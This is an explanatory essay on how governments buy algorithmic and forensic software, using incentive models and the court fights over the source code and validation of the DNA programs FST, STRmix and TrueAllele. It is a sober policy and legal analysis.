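# When the buyer of an AI system is not the person it acts upon

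## Who sells, who buys and who is judged

Government agencies use software to help decide how long a prisoner stays in custody, whether a benefit claimant committed fraud, which treatments a public health programme will pay for and whether a suspect's DNA was on a weapon. Private vendors supply most of the AI systems in the public sector, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of what sellers tell American local governments about their AI products. Agencies buy these systems through public procurement, the formal process for acquiring goods and services from outside companies. Governments designed that process for goods and basic services, according to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early-warning software in education, and officials now use it to settle how an algorithm will treat people.

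Each of these purchases involves three parties. The seller makes or licenses the system. The buyer, a public agency such as a police department or state benefits office, pays for the system and uses its results. The person acted upon is the defendant, prisoner, claimant or patient whom the result concerns, and who had no part in the purchase. Some of the products use machine learning. Others, such as the machines police use to test drivers' breath for alcohol, run ordinary programs. Both kinds are bought under the same arrangement, which causes most of the problems.

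In an ordinary purchase, the buyer suffers from the product's defects. Someone whose new washing machine floods the kitchen returns it, complains to friends and buys another brand next time. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that, for many widely sold products, this pressure is strong enough that lawsuits by injured customers add little to safety. But when an oil spill ruins fishermen or a chemical plant explodes beside people's homes, the company's sales need not suffer, because the victims never bought anything from it. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think the case for making firms pay is stronger when the injured are strangers.

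A defendant whom a program wrongly links to a crime is a stranger in this sense, and in one respect is worse off than the fisherman. No customer of the oil company wanted the spill, but the program's buyer can mistake a false match for a sign that the product works. Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022) observe in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* that crime laboratories, police and prosecutors gain directly from solving crimes and winning convictions, and only indirectly, if at all, from avoiding mistaken ones. They describe these customers as imperfect "purchase agents for society".

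### Errors nobody sees, and code nobody may read

The harm from errors falls outside the sale, and often the agency cannot see the errors at all. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even by using it, and Siems and colleagues put forensic software in that class. A laboratory runs a mixed DNA sample through a program because it does not know who left the DNA, so it has no known answer to check the result against. Courts face a similar problem with risk scores, which rank people by their estimated chance of some future event, such as a new arrest. A judge who detains someone because of a high score will never learn what that person would have done if released.

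Agencies also tend to know little about how their systems work. Kuehnert and colleagues describe a study in which Brauneis and Goodman sent open-records requests to 42 American agencies and found that the agencies consistently lacked basic facts about their algorithms, such as which data the developers had trained them on. One response is the "FactSheet", a form with 23 open questions for sellers about a system's design, data and testing, written by the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Sellers often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk chore, and many answers lacked the detail about design and evaluation that an agency would need to judge the product. The form did help to start a conversation between sellers and agencies. But sellers know that competitors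 and lawyers may read their answers too, and the coalition's own review mainly checks whether the answers are complete.

Competition does not solve this problem. If a rival company offers a more accurate program, the agency cannot easily tell that it is more accurate, and Siems and colleagues add that all the competitors respond to the same skewed demand.

Secrecy is worth money to the seller. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then translate it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine runs and that few people can read. An agency that installs a program usually holds only the object code, so it can learn little about how the program works. *Innovating Criminal Justice* (Ram, 2018) makes this point about forensic tools. Sellers keep the source code as a trade secret. American law protects commercial information as a trade secret if it is secret, if secrecy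 makes it more valuable, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Trade secrecy is usually defended as a way to stop competitors from copying a product without paying to develop it. That is a reasonable worry, but according to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, secrecy can also hide a poor product and leave police and prosecutors relying on advertising. Sometimes the buyer helps keep the secret. Ram describes how Harris Corporation, which sold police most of their "stingrays" (devices that turn a mobile phone into a tracker), got the federal government to help hide even the existence of the devices from defence lawyers and courts, partly on the ground that the information was commercially valuable.

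Siems and colleagues doubt that the copying argument is strong for forensic software. Copyright would still stop a rival from reusing the code. The rival would also have to pay for its own validation studies, which test a program on samples whose true answer is known, and then persuade laboratories to switch. They concede that the argument is harder to dismiss for a company that sells mainly to private business, which might stay out of the forensic market if courts could order it to disclose its code. In that case, they propose disclosing the code under confidentiality.

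### How a court can look inside

In a lawsuit or a prosecution, the person acted upon has some legal means of examining the system. During discovery, each side must hand over relevant material. A seller that wants to keep its code out of discovery may claim a privilege, which is a right to withhold relevant evidence. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that courts should not recognise such a privilege for trade secrets in criminal cases, because it harms defendants and the owner of the secret does not need it. Most trial courts have disagreed.

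A protective order is a compromise between fully publishing confidential material and refusing to disclose it. The court lets one side examine the material under set conditions, for instance on a single computer in a locked room and with a promise not to copy it. Companies that sue each other over trade secrets routinely use such orders. Siems and colleagues would go further and make most disclosures about forensic tools public.

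The other occasion is the admissibility hearing, at which a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for trial. American courts apply one of two tests. Under the Frye test, from a 1923 decision, the judge considers whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. Under the Daubert test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1993 and which federal courts and most states now follow, the judge considers whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards control its use and how widely experts accept it. Judges rely heavily on validation studies under both tests. Because the hearing examines the method itself, a ruling against a program can hurt its seller in other cases too.

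### What the contract cannot specify

An agency would find it difficult to solve all this by writing a better contract. The standard account of why is *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), which asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. Its main case is a private prison.

The contract fixes a price and some features of the service, such as the number of meals a day. Nobody can list in advance every situation that will matter, so it leaves gaps. Within those gaps the contractor can put effort into cutting costs (an amount *e*) or into improving quality (an amount *i*). Hart and colleagues write society's benefit *B* and the contractor's running cost *C* as

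B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service, c(e) is the money saved by cost-cutting, b(e) is the resulting loss of quality, and β(i) is the value of improvements net of their own cost. All quantities, including effort, are in dollars.

For society, cost-cutting should continue until one more dollar of effort brings in exactly one dollar after subtracting the lost quality: c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, where ′ means the effect of one more dollar of effort. A contractor who controls the prison keeps the savings and pays nothing for the lost quality, so he continues until c′(e) = 1. Because each further cut saves less than the one before, he cuts more than is best for society. He also improves too little. He must strike a new bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and if they split the gain equally, he stops at ½β′(i) = 1, when society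 would want β′(i) = 1. The whole argument assumes that none of this breaches the contract.

Hart and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was thin. In a comparison by the state of Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to staff and prisoners over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons. It also reported 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state played these numbers down because the prisons may have kept records differently. The other case was a New Jersey detention centre that a company named ESMOR ran for the federal immigration service. ESMOR had underbid a competitor, partly by assuming lower wages. The contract described the types of worker it should hire, but loosely enough that the company could employ guards whose previous job was watching goods in warehouses. ESMOR also broke the contract's terms on training, and the immigration service did little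 about it. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

A software seller can save money by skipping tests, much as a contractor can by hiring cheaper guards. A contract can easily specify the price, the number of users and how fast the program returns a result. Specifying how the program should behave on a DNA sample more degraded than any in the seller's tests, or on a claimant whose employer filed its records late, is much harder. A seller that does not test those cases still meets its contract.

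The comparison with prisons is imperfect, in ways that make the problem look worse in one respect and better in another. Hart and colleagues begin with an official who wants what society wants, so the lost quality b(e) hurts the government. An agency that is barely affected by the errors has less reason to ask for better quality. But Hart and colleagues also think contracting works well for weapons, because a government can require a weapon to meet stated performance tests, and software can face similar tests. An agency could demand a maximum error rate on samples with known answers, though agencies may not ask for this or get it.

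Writing the software in-house doesn't clearly solve the problem either. In the same model, a public employee needs approval for every change and so takes lost quality into account, but keeps little of the gain from any improvement and so makes too few. Which arrangement is better depends on how much the contractor's cost-cutting damages quality. The damage is small for rubbish collection, but Hart and colleagues thought that for prisons it might be about as large as the savings.

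### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company sells a fraud-detection program to a state benefits agency. Careful testing would cost the company $400,000 a year and prevent 20 wrong results a year. Each wrong result costs the person acted upon $50,000 in lost benefits, penalties and legal bills, or $1 million for all 20. Each costs the agency $2,000 in staff time, or $40,000 for all 20, whether or not anyone notices the mistake.

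Testing is worth doing, since it costs $400,000 and saves $1,040,000. But the agency, looking at its own budget, would pay at most $40,000 extra for a tested program. The people who would save the other $1 million have no part in the purchase, so the company does not test unless something else gives it a reason to.

The company could change its mind about testing if it expected to pay for its errors. The chance of detection is the probability that someone notices a wrong result and traces it to the program. The seller's cost per error is what the company then loses through penalties, damages or lost sales. Testing pays for the company when 20 errors, multiplied by the chance of detection and the cost per detected error, come to at least $400,000.

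| Chance of detection | Cost per detected error at which testing pays |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $400,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 4 | $80,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $40,000 |
| Every error | $20,000 |

If people detect one error in ten, each detected error has to cost the company $200,000 to make testing worthwhile, four times the victim's $50,000 loss. If they detect one in two, $40,000 is enough. Ordinary damages covering the victim's loss would therefore persuade the company to test in the second case but not in the first.

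Based on this example, we can ask of any safeguard whether it raises the chance of detection, raises the seller's cost per error, or makes the agency bear the person's loss.

Detection becomes more likely when a court orders the seller to disclose its source code, when an outside laboratory tests the system on samples with known answers, or when the agency has an audit right, a contract term that lets it or someone it names inspect and test the system. As the table shows, the more likely detection is, the smaller the penalty the law needs to impose. Someone also has to trace the error to the program. If a claimant wins an appeal and the agency only corrects the file, the seller loses nothing.

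Damages, fines and cancelled contracts raise the seller's cost per error. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell argue that courts should ordinarily award more than the victim's loss if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. To make up fully for a one-in-ten chance of detection, a court would multiply the $50,000 loss by ten and award $500,000. Few sellers face awards like this. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to raise the seller's cost. In their later article on product liability, Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar an injured person receives, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

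Making the agency bear the loss can give the seller a reason to build a safer system, because the agency is its customer. Hay and Spier (2004), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study products such as lawnmowers and guns, whose users can injure other people. If users must pay for the injuries they cause and have the money to do so, they will pay extra for a safe product, and manufacturers will supply it even if they are not liable themselves. If users cannot pay, demand for safety falls and manufacturers invest too little in it. An agency that the law shields from damages is in much the same position as a user who cannot pay. Where buyers are alike, Hay and Spier propose charging the user first and the manufacturer for whatever the user cannot cover. They warn that when buyers differ in wealth or in how much harm they do, this rule can make products too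 safe for some buyers or shrink the market too far.

In the invented example, an agency that had to compensate people for every wrong result would save $1,040,000 a year by insisting on testing, so it would pay the company's $400,000. But an agency compensates only the people whose wrong results are discovered. If one in ten were discovered, testing would save the agency $140,000 a year, counting its own staff time, which is too little for it to buy the testing. If half were discovered, it would save $540,000 a year and would buy the testing.

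### What already restrains agencies and sellers

Real agencies, unlike the invented one, care about more than their budgets. Kuehnert and colleagues note that public servants remain legally and ethically accountable for decisions they make with a program's help. Many also have professional duties, and a forensic scientist who reports a false match or a doctor who denies needed care can face consequences beyond a budget cut. Voters can punish a governor for a scandal over benefits. The courts are the most important check. Siems and colleagues treat admissibility rules and cross-examination as the legal system's main way of closing the gap between what prosecutors want from a tool and what the public wants from it.

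Most of these restraints work only after someone has noticed an error. Voters, for example, cannot react to mistakes that nobody has counted. The courts also protect some people better than others. A criminal defendant has a lawyer and, unless the case ends in a plea bargain, a trial. Someone whose benefits stop usually has no appointed lawyer and may know nothing about the decision except that a letter came.

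Sellers have reputations to protect. Makers of DNA software list favourable court rulings on their websites, since a laboratory wants results that a judge will admit. A finding that a program is unreliable could lose its maker sales across the country, and this probably does more to keep such companies careful than any fine. But buyers can accept a record of court victories in place of evidence of accuracy. When Cuyahoga County, Ohio, bought the DNA program TrueAllele, its purchasing papers listed as "a great advantage" that the laboratory would not have to go through an admissibility hearing, because the program had already been through hearings in six states, including Ohio. Polinsky and Shavell's point about widely sold products also applies here. Market pressure is weaker when a product has few buyers and little publicity, and Ram describes government as the sole or main purchaser of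 criminal-justice technology.

Hart and colleagues considered whether someone else could choose well on behalf of the person affected. They imagined judges sending convicts to the best-run private prisons, so that good prisons would win business. They thought this might work, but some judges might prefer harsher prisons, and contractors would then compete to be harsh. Likewise, whether an agency chooses well for the people it judges depends on what the agency wants.

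The last point in the sellers' favour is that the software replaced an unreliable method. Analysts used to interpret mixed DNA samples by eye, and often disagreed or gave up. Ram, a critic of secrecy in these products, accepts that well-designed and well-tested algorithms can do better, and quotes a 2016 report in which the US president's science advisers judged such programs a major improvement over purely subjective interpretation. An agency that dropped a flawed program and went back to interpreting samples by eye could easily make more mistakes, and those would be no easier to detect.

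## New York's FST and STRmix: how DNA software works and how its errors were found

Two of the programs that replaced interpretation of DNA by eye had errors. New York City's crime laboratory wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it in casework. Government scientists in New Zealand and South Australia wrote STRmix, which became the most widely used program of its kind in the United States. Both do probabilistic genotyping, which applies a statistical model to DNA mixed from several people or to samples too small to interpret by hand. A defence expert found the problems in FST by reading its source code. Laboratory staff and the developers found the faults in STRmix, mostly by redoing its calculations.

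### From a swab to a likelihood ratio

Lemieux (2025), the judge who had to decide whether a murder jury could hear STRmix results, explains the method at length in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*. Before the software is used, a technician extracts the DNA, measures it and copies certain stretches of it millions of times. At each of these locations (one New Jersey laboratory uses 24), people differ in how long the stretch is. Everyone has two versions, one from each parent, which may be identical, and the pair is the person's genotype at that location. A machine then sorts the copies by length, since short fragments travel faster through a polymer than long ones, and plots them as a row of peaks. A peak's position shows which version is present, and its height shows roughly how much of it there is.

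If only one person left the sample, an analyst can read the chart directly. A suspect with versions 3 and 5 cannot have left a sample that shows 2 and 4. If two people left it in very unequal amounts, the analyst can assign the tall peaks to one and the short peaks to the other. With two roughly equal contributors, or with three or more, the analyst usually can't do this, because nothing on the chart shows which peak came from whom.

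Peaks become unreliable in small samples. A version that is present may leave no peak because too few copies reached the test, which analysts call drop-out. Contamination can cause drop-in, a peak that belongs to nobody in the mixture. The copying step also produces "stutter", a false peak right beside a true one. Each laboratory sets a minimum height and ignores peaks below it.

Before running the program, the analyst decides whether the chart holds enough information and enters the number of contributors. That number is a judgment, because people often share versions and the DNA of four people can look like that of three. Keith Inman, a forensic scientist who testified for the defence in *Caneiro*, said that too low an estimate could shrink the result for a true contributor, or cause someone to be wrongly included or excluded. He thought it legitimate to run the program several times with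 different numbers, but called deciding which result was correct "a harder problem".

STRmix then looks for combinations of genotypes that could explain the peaks. It starts from a random combination, with assumed levels of decay and amounts of DNA from each person, and changes these in small random steps, keeping the changes that account for the peaks reasonably well. This procedure is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The first 100,000 accepted steps only bring the program into a plausible region. After that, it counts how often it accepts each combination and converts the counts into weights between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means that no other combination explains the peaks. STRmix runs eight of these searches side by side. John Buckleton, one of its creators, testified that about 90% of the time all eight end up in similar places, and that otherwise one ends up somewhere else. The program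 reports a figure for how much the searches disagree, and a value much above 1.2 is a warning to the analyst.

The weights go into the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of these peaks if the suspect contributed) ÷ (probability of these peaks if an unrelated person contributed instead)

Suppose that 2% of people have the suspect's genotype at one location. Before anyone looks at the sample, the chance that an unknown contributor has that genotype is 0.02. The program fits the peaks and gives the genotype a weight of 0.4. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the likelihood ratio is the new figure divided by the old one: 0.4 / 0.02 = 20. If a rival program, or the same program with different settings, gave a weight of 0.1, the ratio would be 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. (In this simplified version the weight already reflects how common each genotype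 is. STRmix brings in those figures at a later step, but it compares the same two probabilities.)

The program multiplies the ratios from separate locations together. A ratio of 20 at each of ten locations gives a total of about 10 trillion, while a ratio of 5 at each gives about 10 million. The fourfold difference, which would look modest at any single location, becomes a difference of 4¹⁰, or about a million-fold. Both totals point towards the suspect.

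Even a large ratio is not the probability that the suspect left the DNA. The odds that he did are the ratio multiplied by the odds before the test. Inman gives the example of a ratio of 10,000, which a common American reporting scale describes as "strong support", in a population of eight million. About 800 people would match as well by chance, so if nothing else pointed to the suspect, the odds after the test would still be about 800 to 1 against his having left the DNA.

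### How far to trust the number

DNA programs can give very different results in real cases. William Thompson's 2023 study of a single case found that STRmix and its main American competitor, TrueAllele, gave very different ratios. The US president's science advisers noted in 2016 that TrueAllele and another program had led to different conclusions about the same mixture in a New York prosecution. Upturn, a nonprofit that files briefs in disputes over technology, has also cited that case.

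Some comparisons of this kind are unfair. In a brief to a New Jersey court, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cited a Pennsylvania case in which TrueAllele's figure was 189 billion and a competitor's was 13,000. STRmix (2021), a reply by the software's developers, points out that the lower figure came from an older technique that ignores the heights of the peaks. A method that discards information can produce a lower ratio.

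Judging which answer is better requires samples whose contributors are known. In one study that Lemieux cites, 1.35% of non-contributors received a ratio above 1, meaning that the result at least weakly favoured their presence. The figure was 2.76% for four-person mixtures. The program wrongly excluded 2.07% of true contributors. The FBI's laboratory found that STRmix wrongly included 0.1% of non-contributors, or 1.7% when the analyst assumed one contributor too many, and wrongly excluded 6.1% of true contributors.

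The developers object to calling these errors. They argue that a person who happens to share many versions with a mixture should get a ratio above 1, because the DNA does resemble that person's. This is a fair point about the method, and a ratio of 3 is weak evidence anyway, but a defendant may have no way to show that the resemblance is a coincidence. A federal appeals court has observed that a ratio of 100 is more likely to be a false inclusion than a ratio of one million, so courts should worry most about the modest ratios that an analyst describes as support.

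The president's science advisers judged in 2016 that probabilistic genotyping was promising and that the evidence supported its validity within a limited range. They asked for more tests on mixtures with little DNA or very unequal contributors, carried out by or with researchers who had no stake in the programs. Buckleton and his colleagues responded by pooling STRmix validation studies from 31 laboratories. The studies covered 2,825 mixtures of three to six people and compared them with about 20 million simulated people who had not contributed. This added a large amount of evidence, but STRmix's developers helped assemble it. In December 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, reviewed the field and found still too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable its methods are.

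### FST: the agency keeps its own secret

The city's laboratory both developed and used FST, so the interests of seller and buyer were the same. Even so, it kept the code from defendants until 2016, when a federal judge ordered it to give access to a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer at an Ohio firm that reviews DNA evidence.

Adams found that the program behaved in ways its validation had not covered. Upturn, relying mainly on articles in the magazine of the national association of criminal defence lawyers, describes a hidden function that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. It also reports that the code did not seem to carry out the method the laboratory had tested in its validation studies. These accounts come from the defence side. If they are right, the studies described a different program from the one in use, so they could not have revealed the problem however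 many samples they contained, or given a judge reason to suspect it.

In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court later criticised trial courts for admitting FST evidence on the basis of an insular validation, in which the laboratory had in effect approved its own program. In *State v. Rochat* (2022), a New Jersey appeals court accepted the concept of likelihood ratios but not FST, the program that had produced them.

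Bringing the work in-house moved the secret from a seller to the agency and did not make errors easier to detect. A public laboratory that prepares evidence for prosecutors has its own reasons to dislike an opposing expert reading its code, and the usual defence of secrecy, that competitors would copy the product, explains little here. Because the laboratory wrote the program itself, there was also no purchase contract through which anyone could demand an audit. When many laboratories buy the same program, staff at some of them may notice that it is behaving oddly. FST lacked this check because the laboratory that ran it had also written it.

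### Who found the STRmix faults

STRmix also began as a government project. Buckleton testified that he and his colleagues wrote it for Australia and New Zealand because licences for TrueAllele cost too much, and that it became a commercial product in about 2014, after American laboratories showed interest. New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research, where he works, tests each version and pays the South Australian laboratory 10% of licence sales, about $1 million a year, which implies annual sales of roughly $10 million. Buckleton earns a civil servant's salary and does not own the software, so sales benefit his employer but bring him little personally.

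Coding faults in STRmix were found in 2014 and 2015. In March 2015 the authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that one fault had affected about 60 criminal cases. The laboratory there issued new statements in 24 of those cases.

Accounts conflict on how these faults were found, which matters for deciding what defendants should be able to see. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code and cited the STRmix errors as an example of what forced disclosure had exposed. Briefs in the case had encouraged this view. The ACLU wrote that "independent researchers" had found the errors, and Upturn treated the Queensland cases as a warning about programs that no outsider had examined.

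In their reply, the developers count 14 faults in released versions. Users noticed two and the developers one because results looked odd in use. The other eleven were found by recalculating the program's intermediate results and getting a different answer. One user found three of these while testing the program for his laboratory, and the developers found eight. Nobody found any by reading the source code, although outsiders had inspected it three times and the developers now know that some of the faults were in it then.

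The developers' account of the Queensland faults is better supported. Much of it comes from people with a reason to defend the program, but the count is specific, and Inman, a defence witness, confirmed a central part of it at the *Caneiro* hearing. Steven Myers, of the California Department of Justice, had recalculated the program's results by hand. Buckleton said that Myers found three faults by working through every calculation for individual samples in a spreadsheet. The critics in *Pickett* relied on a newspaper report, which did not show that code review had uncovered anything.

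Reading the code may still be useful. Adams had also examined STRmix for an earlier case in Washington State, *State v. Fair*, and testified that he had learned important things about how it worked that he could not have learned any other way. The judge went further, writing that Adams had found potential issues that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". The developers reply that those words are not in his testimony, which is true of the passage they quote. A protective order prevented Adams from saying exactly what he had seen, so outsiders cannot settle the point.

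The developers also maintain that the faults were small. They say that a review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found only 22 in which the Queensland fault had occurred. In Queensland, they say, the corrected ratios changed slightly or not at all, and every correction came before the case was heard. Some reported ratios stayed the same because Australian laboratories report anything above 100 billion as 100 billion, which hides changes above that level. In the best-known case, a murder, the old and new ratios were apparently identical. The developers' claim that no fault has ever affected a conviction rests on their own review of the cases.

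This kind of checking was possible because STRmix writes out every step of every calculation, so a skilled user with enough time can test it without seeing the source code. A seller can provide such output without giving competitors its code, and it raises the chance of finding errors in a way that letting someone read the code on a laptop in a locked room may not. Checking the output works best for finding places where the program departs from its developers' published method. It works less well when nobody has published the method accurately, which seems to have been the trouble with FST. It also depends on someone choosing to do work that can take days. Myers did it as a laboratory scientist checking a tool, but a defendant would have to pay someone to do it.

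### The hearing in *State v. Caneiro*

New Jersey's first detailed examination of STRmix came in a murder case. In November 2018, emergency workers responding to a house fire in Colts Neck found a couple and their two children dead. The state charged Paul Caneiro, the husband's brother. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, used STRmix on items from the investigation, and the state police laboratory later ran a newer version on two more samples. The defence asked the court to exclude all the results.

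The developers' policy is to show their code to defence experts who sign a confidentiality agreement. In this case, the two sides negotiated a protective order instead. Adams had three days with the code in November 2022. He could not build a working copy of the program, partly because he lacked a licence file, so he could read the code but not run it. He also could not confirm that it was the version Bode had used. He said he had raised the problem with the developers' lawyers. Lemieux found that Adams had not asked the developers for help, either then or in the eight months before he finished his report.

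Paul Martin, a computer scientist who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, examined both versions. He also ran into problems, told the developers and got what he needed. The defence had hired him to judge the general quality of the code, and he said he had "surfed across all of it" without hunting for bugs. He thought it professional and "quite good", and neither man reported a bug.

The defence had real access but made limited use of it. Lemieux accepted that passing a code review does not prove a program reliable, and blamed the gaps on the experts. He also counted the reviews in the program's favour as a form of peer review, which gives them a lot of credit, since one stalled and the other was cursory.

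The defence's case rested on how STRmix had been checked rather than on bugs. Its software experts argued that a program that can help send someone to prison needs the kind of checking that engineers demand for aircraft. They relied on an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers standard, which for the most critical systems calls for testers who are independent of the developers in methods, management and funding. Adams conceded that STRmix came closer to meeting it than any competing program, but would allow no "partial credit". The developers had written down what the program was supposed to do only after they had built it. Martin said the older version lacked a safeguard against numbers too large for the space set aside for them, and that he had seen no sign of several routine kinds of test. The defence also complained that the developers had written most of the published research,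 and that the one published study of the program's basic validity dated from 2016, before the versions used in the case.

Inman would not have calculated a ratio at all for mixtures containing relatives' DNA. Relatives share versions of DNA, so a man who never touched an object can resemble a mixture that contains the DNA of his father and sister. The usual ratio compares him with an unrelated stranger, which does little to show whether a brother would fit as well. Buckleton answered that STRmix can allow for relatives, and that the mixtures here involved no more than two related people. The state police had included relatives in some of their test mixtures but had not studied the question separately.

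Lemieux admitted the results on 6 March 2025. He applied a test, closely following *Daubert*, that New Jersey had adopted for criminal cases two years earlier. He found that the program could be tested and had been. Buckleton put the number of comparisons with non-contributors at nine billion, and 89 American laboratory systems had validated the program. Peer-reviewed journals had published over a hundred articles on it, 95 by the main developers and 17 by others, and he held that blind peer review was a sufficient safeguard against the authors' interest. Published guidelines governed how laboratories tested the program, and courts elsewhere had generally admitted it. The engineering standard was voluntary, and he declined to treat STRmix like an autopilot. An autopilot's failure causes harm at once, whereas a DNA result reaches a jury through a witness whom the defence can cross-examine.

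That last argument is weaker for the many defendants who plead guilty, because no jury hears the evidence against them tested. The argument from the number of laboratories also needs a qualification. Lemieux reasoned that analysts are salaried scientists with no personal stake in whether a program succeeds. However, the state's first witness, from the Union County prosecutor's laboratory, described a first validation that relied heavily on the developers. Her laboratory prepared the mixtures and sent its data to the developers' institute in New Zealand, which set the program's parameters, ran the analyses and produced all the charts. The samples were new, so this was still a real test of the program, but hardly an independent one. If other laboratories relied on the developers as heavily, the 89 validations provide less independent evidence than they appear to. Neither of the two laboratories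 in Caneiro's case was Union County's.

Lemieux found direct support for STRmix in the evidence itself. State police analysts had read DNA from a pair of jeans by hand in 2018, and Bode's STRmix results for the same jeans pointed to the same person. The two methods also agreed on one of the gloves. This is good evidence that the program works on strong samples, but it can't show much about weak or crowded ones, because nobody can read those by hand.

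Lemieux gave minimal weight to the opinions of Adams and another software expert, Mats Heimdahl, chiefly because they criticised how the developers had built the program but did not show that it gave wrong answers. Inman had received the data underlying the state police validation about six months before he testified. He had found no flaw and wanted six more months to review the data, which he estimated had taken the laboratory thousands of hours to compile. His difficulty suggests that disclosure is less useful without enough time to examine the material. Lemieux left the remaining doubts, including those about relatives, for cross-examination at trial.

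Jury selection began on 5 January 2026, and in February the jury convicted Caneiro on every count after less than five hours of deliberation. The defence asked for a new trial, arguing that the judge had shown hostility to its lead lawyer. Lemieux (2026) refused on 23 April in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, finding that he had intervened in response to specific failures to follow his rulings. On 19 May Caneiro received four consecutive life terms without parole (Murdoch, 2026, News 12 New York).

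## TrueAllele: defendants ask to see the source code

STRmix's developers let defence experts read the program's code if the experts sign a confidentiality agreement. Cybergenetics, the private Pittsburgh company that makes STRmix's main American competitor, TrueAllele, was more restrictive. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, wrote TrueAllele. Crime laboratories can license it, and police and prosecutors can also send Cybergenetics the data from a sample to analyse. Perlin often testifies about the results himself, so the person selling the program is also the prosecution's expert witness.

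By March 2021 prosecutors and defence teams had used TrueAllele in more than 850 criminal cases, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*. Defence teams had tried 20 times to get its source code and failed every time. The laboratories that used the program could not see the code either.

### The early refusals

A Pennsylvania appeals court was the first to rule on TrueAllele, in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012). The judges reasoned that scientists can validate a computerised process without reading the code, and that making the code public would hurt the company commercially. They relied on two peer-reviewed studies and did not mention that Perlin had co-written both.

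In California, prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder, and the trial judge ordered Cybergenetics to hand over the source code. When the company refused, the judge excluded its evidence. An appeals court overturned these rulings in January 2015, in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*. It treated the code as a trade secret that Chubbs could see only if he showed that he needed it. The court held that he had not shown this, because he already had extensive information about the program's method. This is awkward for a defendant, who has to explain what he expects to find in code he has never seen.

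New York's highest court reached a similar result in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), another murder case. It held that TrueAllele was generally accepted and that the trial judge did not have to order disclosure of the source code. Two years earlier the same court had criticised judges for accepting FST on the word of the laboratory that wrote it. Perlin was also involved in most of the published research on TrueAllele, but that research went back to 2009 and included work by several crime laboratories.

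Wakefield also argued that withholding the code violated his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. A lower appeals court had ruled in 2019 that the witness was Perlin, not the program, and that Wakefield's lawyers could cross-examine him. They could ask Perlin about the code but had no way to check his answers.

### What Corey Pickett had to show

On 16 April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara nearby, and police recovered two handguns and a ski mask. The state laboratory linked Pickett to the mask by traditional methods but could not interpret the samples from the guns. Cybergenetics reported that Pickett's DNA was on one of the guns and on the mask. It did not link Ferrara to any of the items.

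Perlin testified for two days at a Frye hearing in April 2019. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of how Cybergenetics had developed and tested it. The trial judge refused. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision on 3 February 2021 and ordered disclosure under a protective order.

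The court accepted that the code was a trade secret. Once a company has established that, the defendant must show a "particularized need" for the material, and the judge weighs four things:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering the state to try to produce it, including support from expert testimony;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, for example with a protective order;
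4. anything else particular to the case.

Pickett's main support was a 24-page declaration in which Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who had examined FST and STRmix, explained which materials he needed and why. In an earlier case about a device that makes three-dimensional images of bullets, the same court had set aside an order to disclose algorithms because the record contained nothing so concrete. For the last factor, the judges pointed out that a laboratory can check a breath test against a blood sample, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against. They concluded that reading the code was the closest substitute for such a check.

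They also held that computer scientists were among the experts whose acceptance mattered. By the court's count, 18 other courts, including the one in *Chubbs*, had refused access to TrueAllele's code, but none had asked whether the code correctly implemented the published method. Many had relied on *Foley* without checking who wrote its two studies, and the judges called the result a "house of cards".

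The opinion's reliance on the STRmix errors was a weakness, and the judges conceded in passing that testing had found those errors first. At the *Caneiro* hearing four years later, Lemieux noted that Mats Heimdahl, who co-wrote one of the expert briefs in *Pickett*, had taken claims about errors in other programs from newspapers without checking them. Cross-examination showed that the claims were inaccurate.

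The Attorney General of New Jersey went too far the other way in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, asserting that code review had never uncovered an error in this kind of software. FST is a partial counterexample, because Adams found an undisclosed change in its code. According to *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews*, which he and Matthews, a computer scientist, filed in a federal case, the New York laboratory had itself noticed a defect after finishing its validation and had changed the program without telling anyone. Outside testers would have been less likely to find the change, since they had no reason to look for it.

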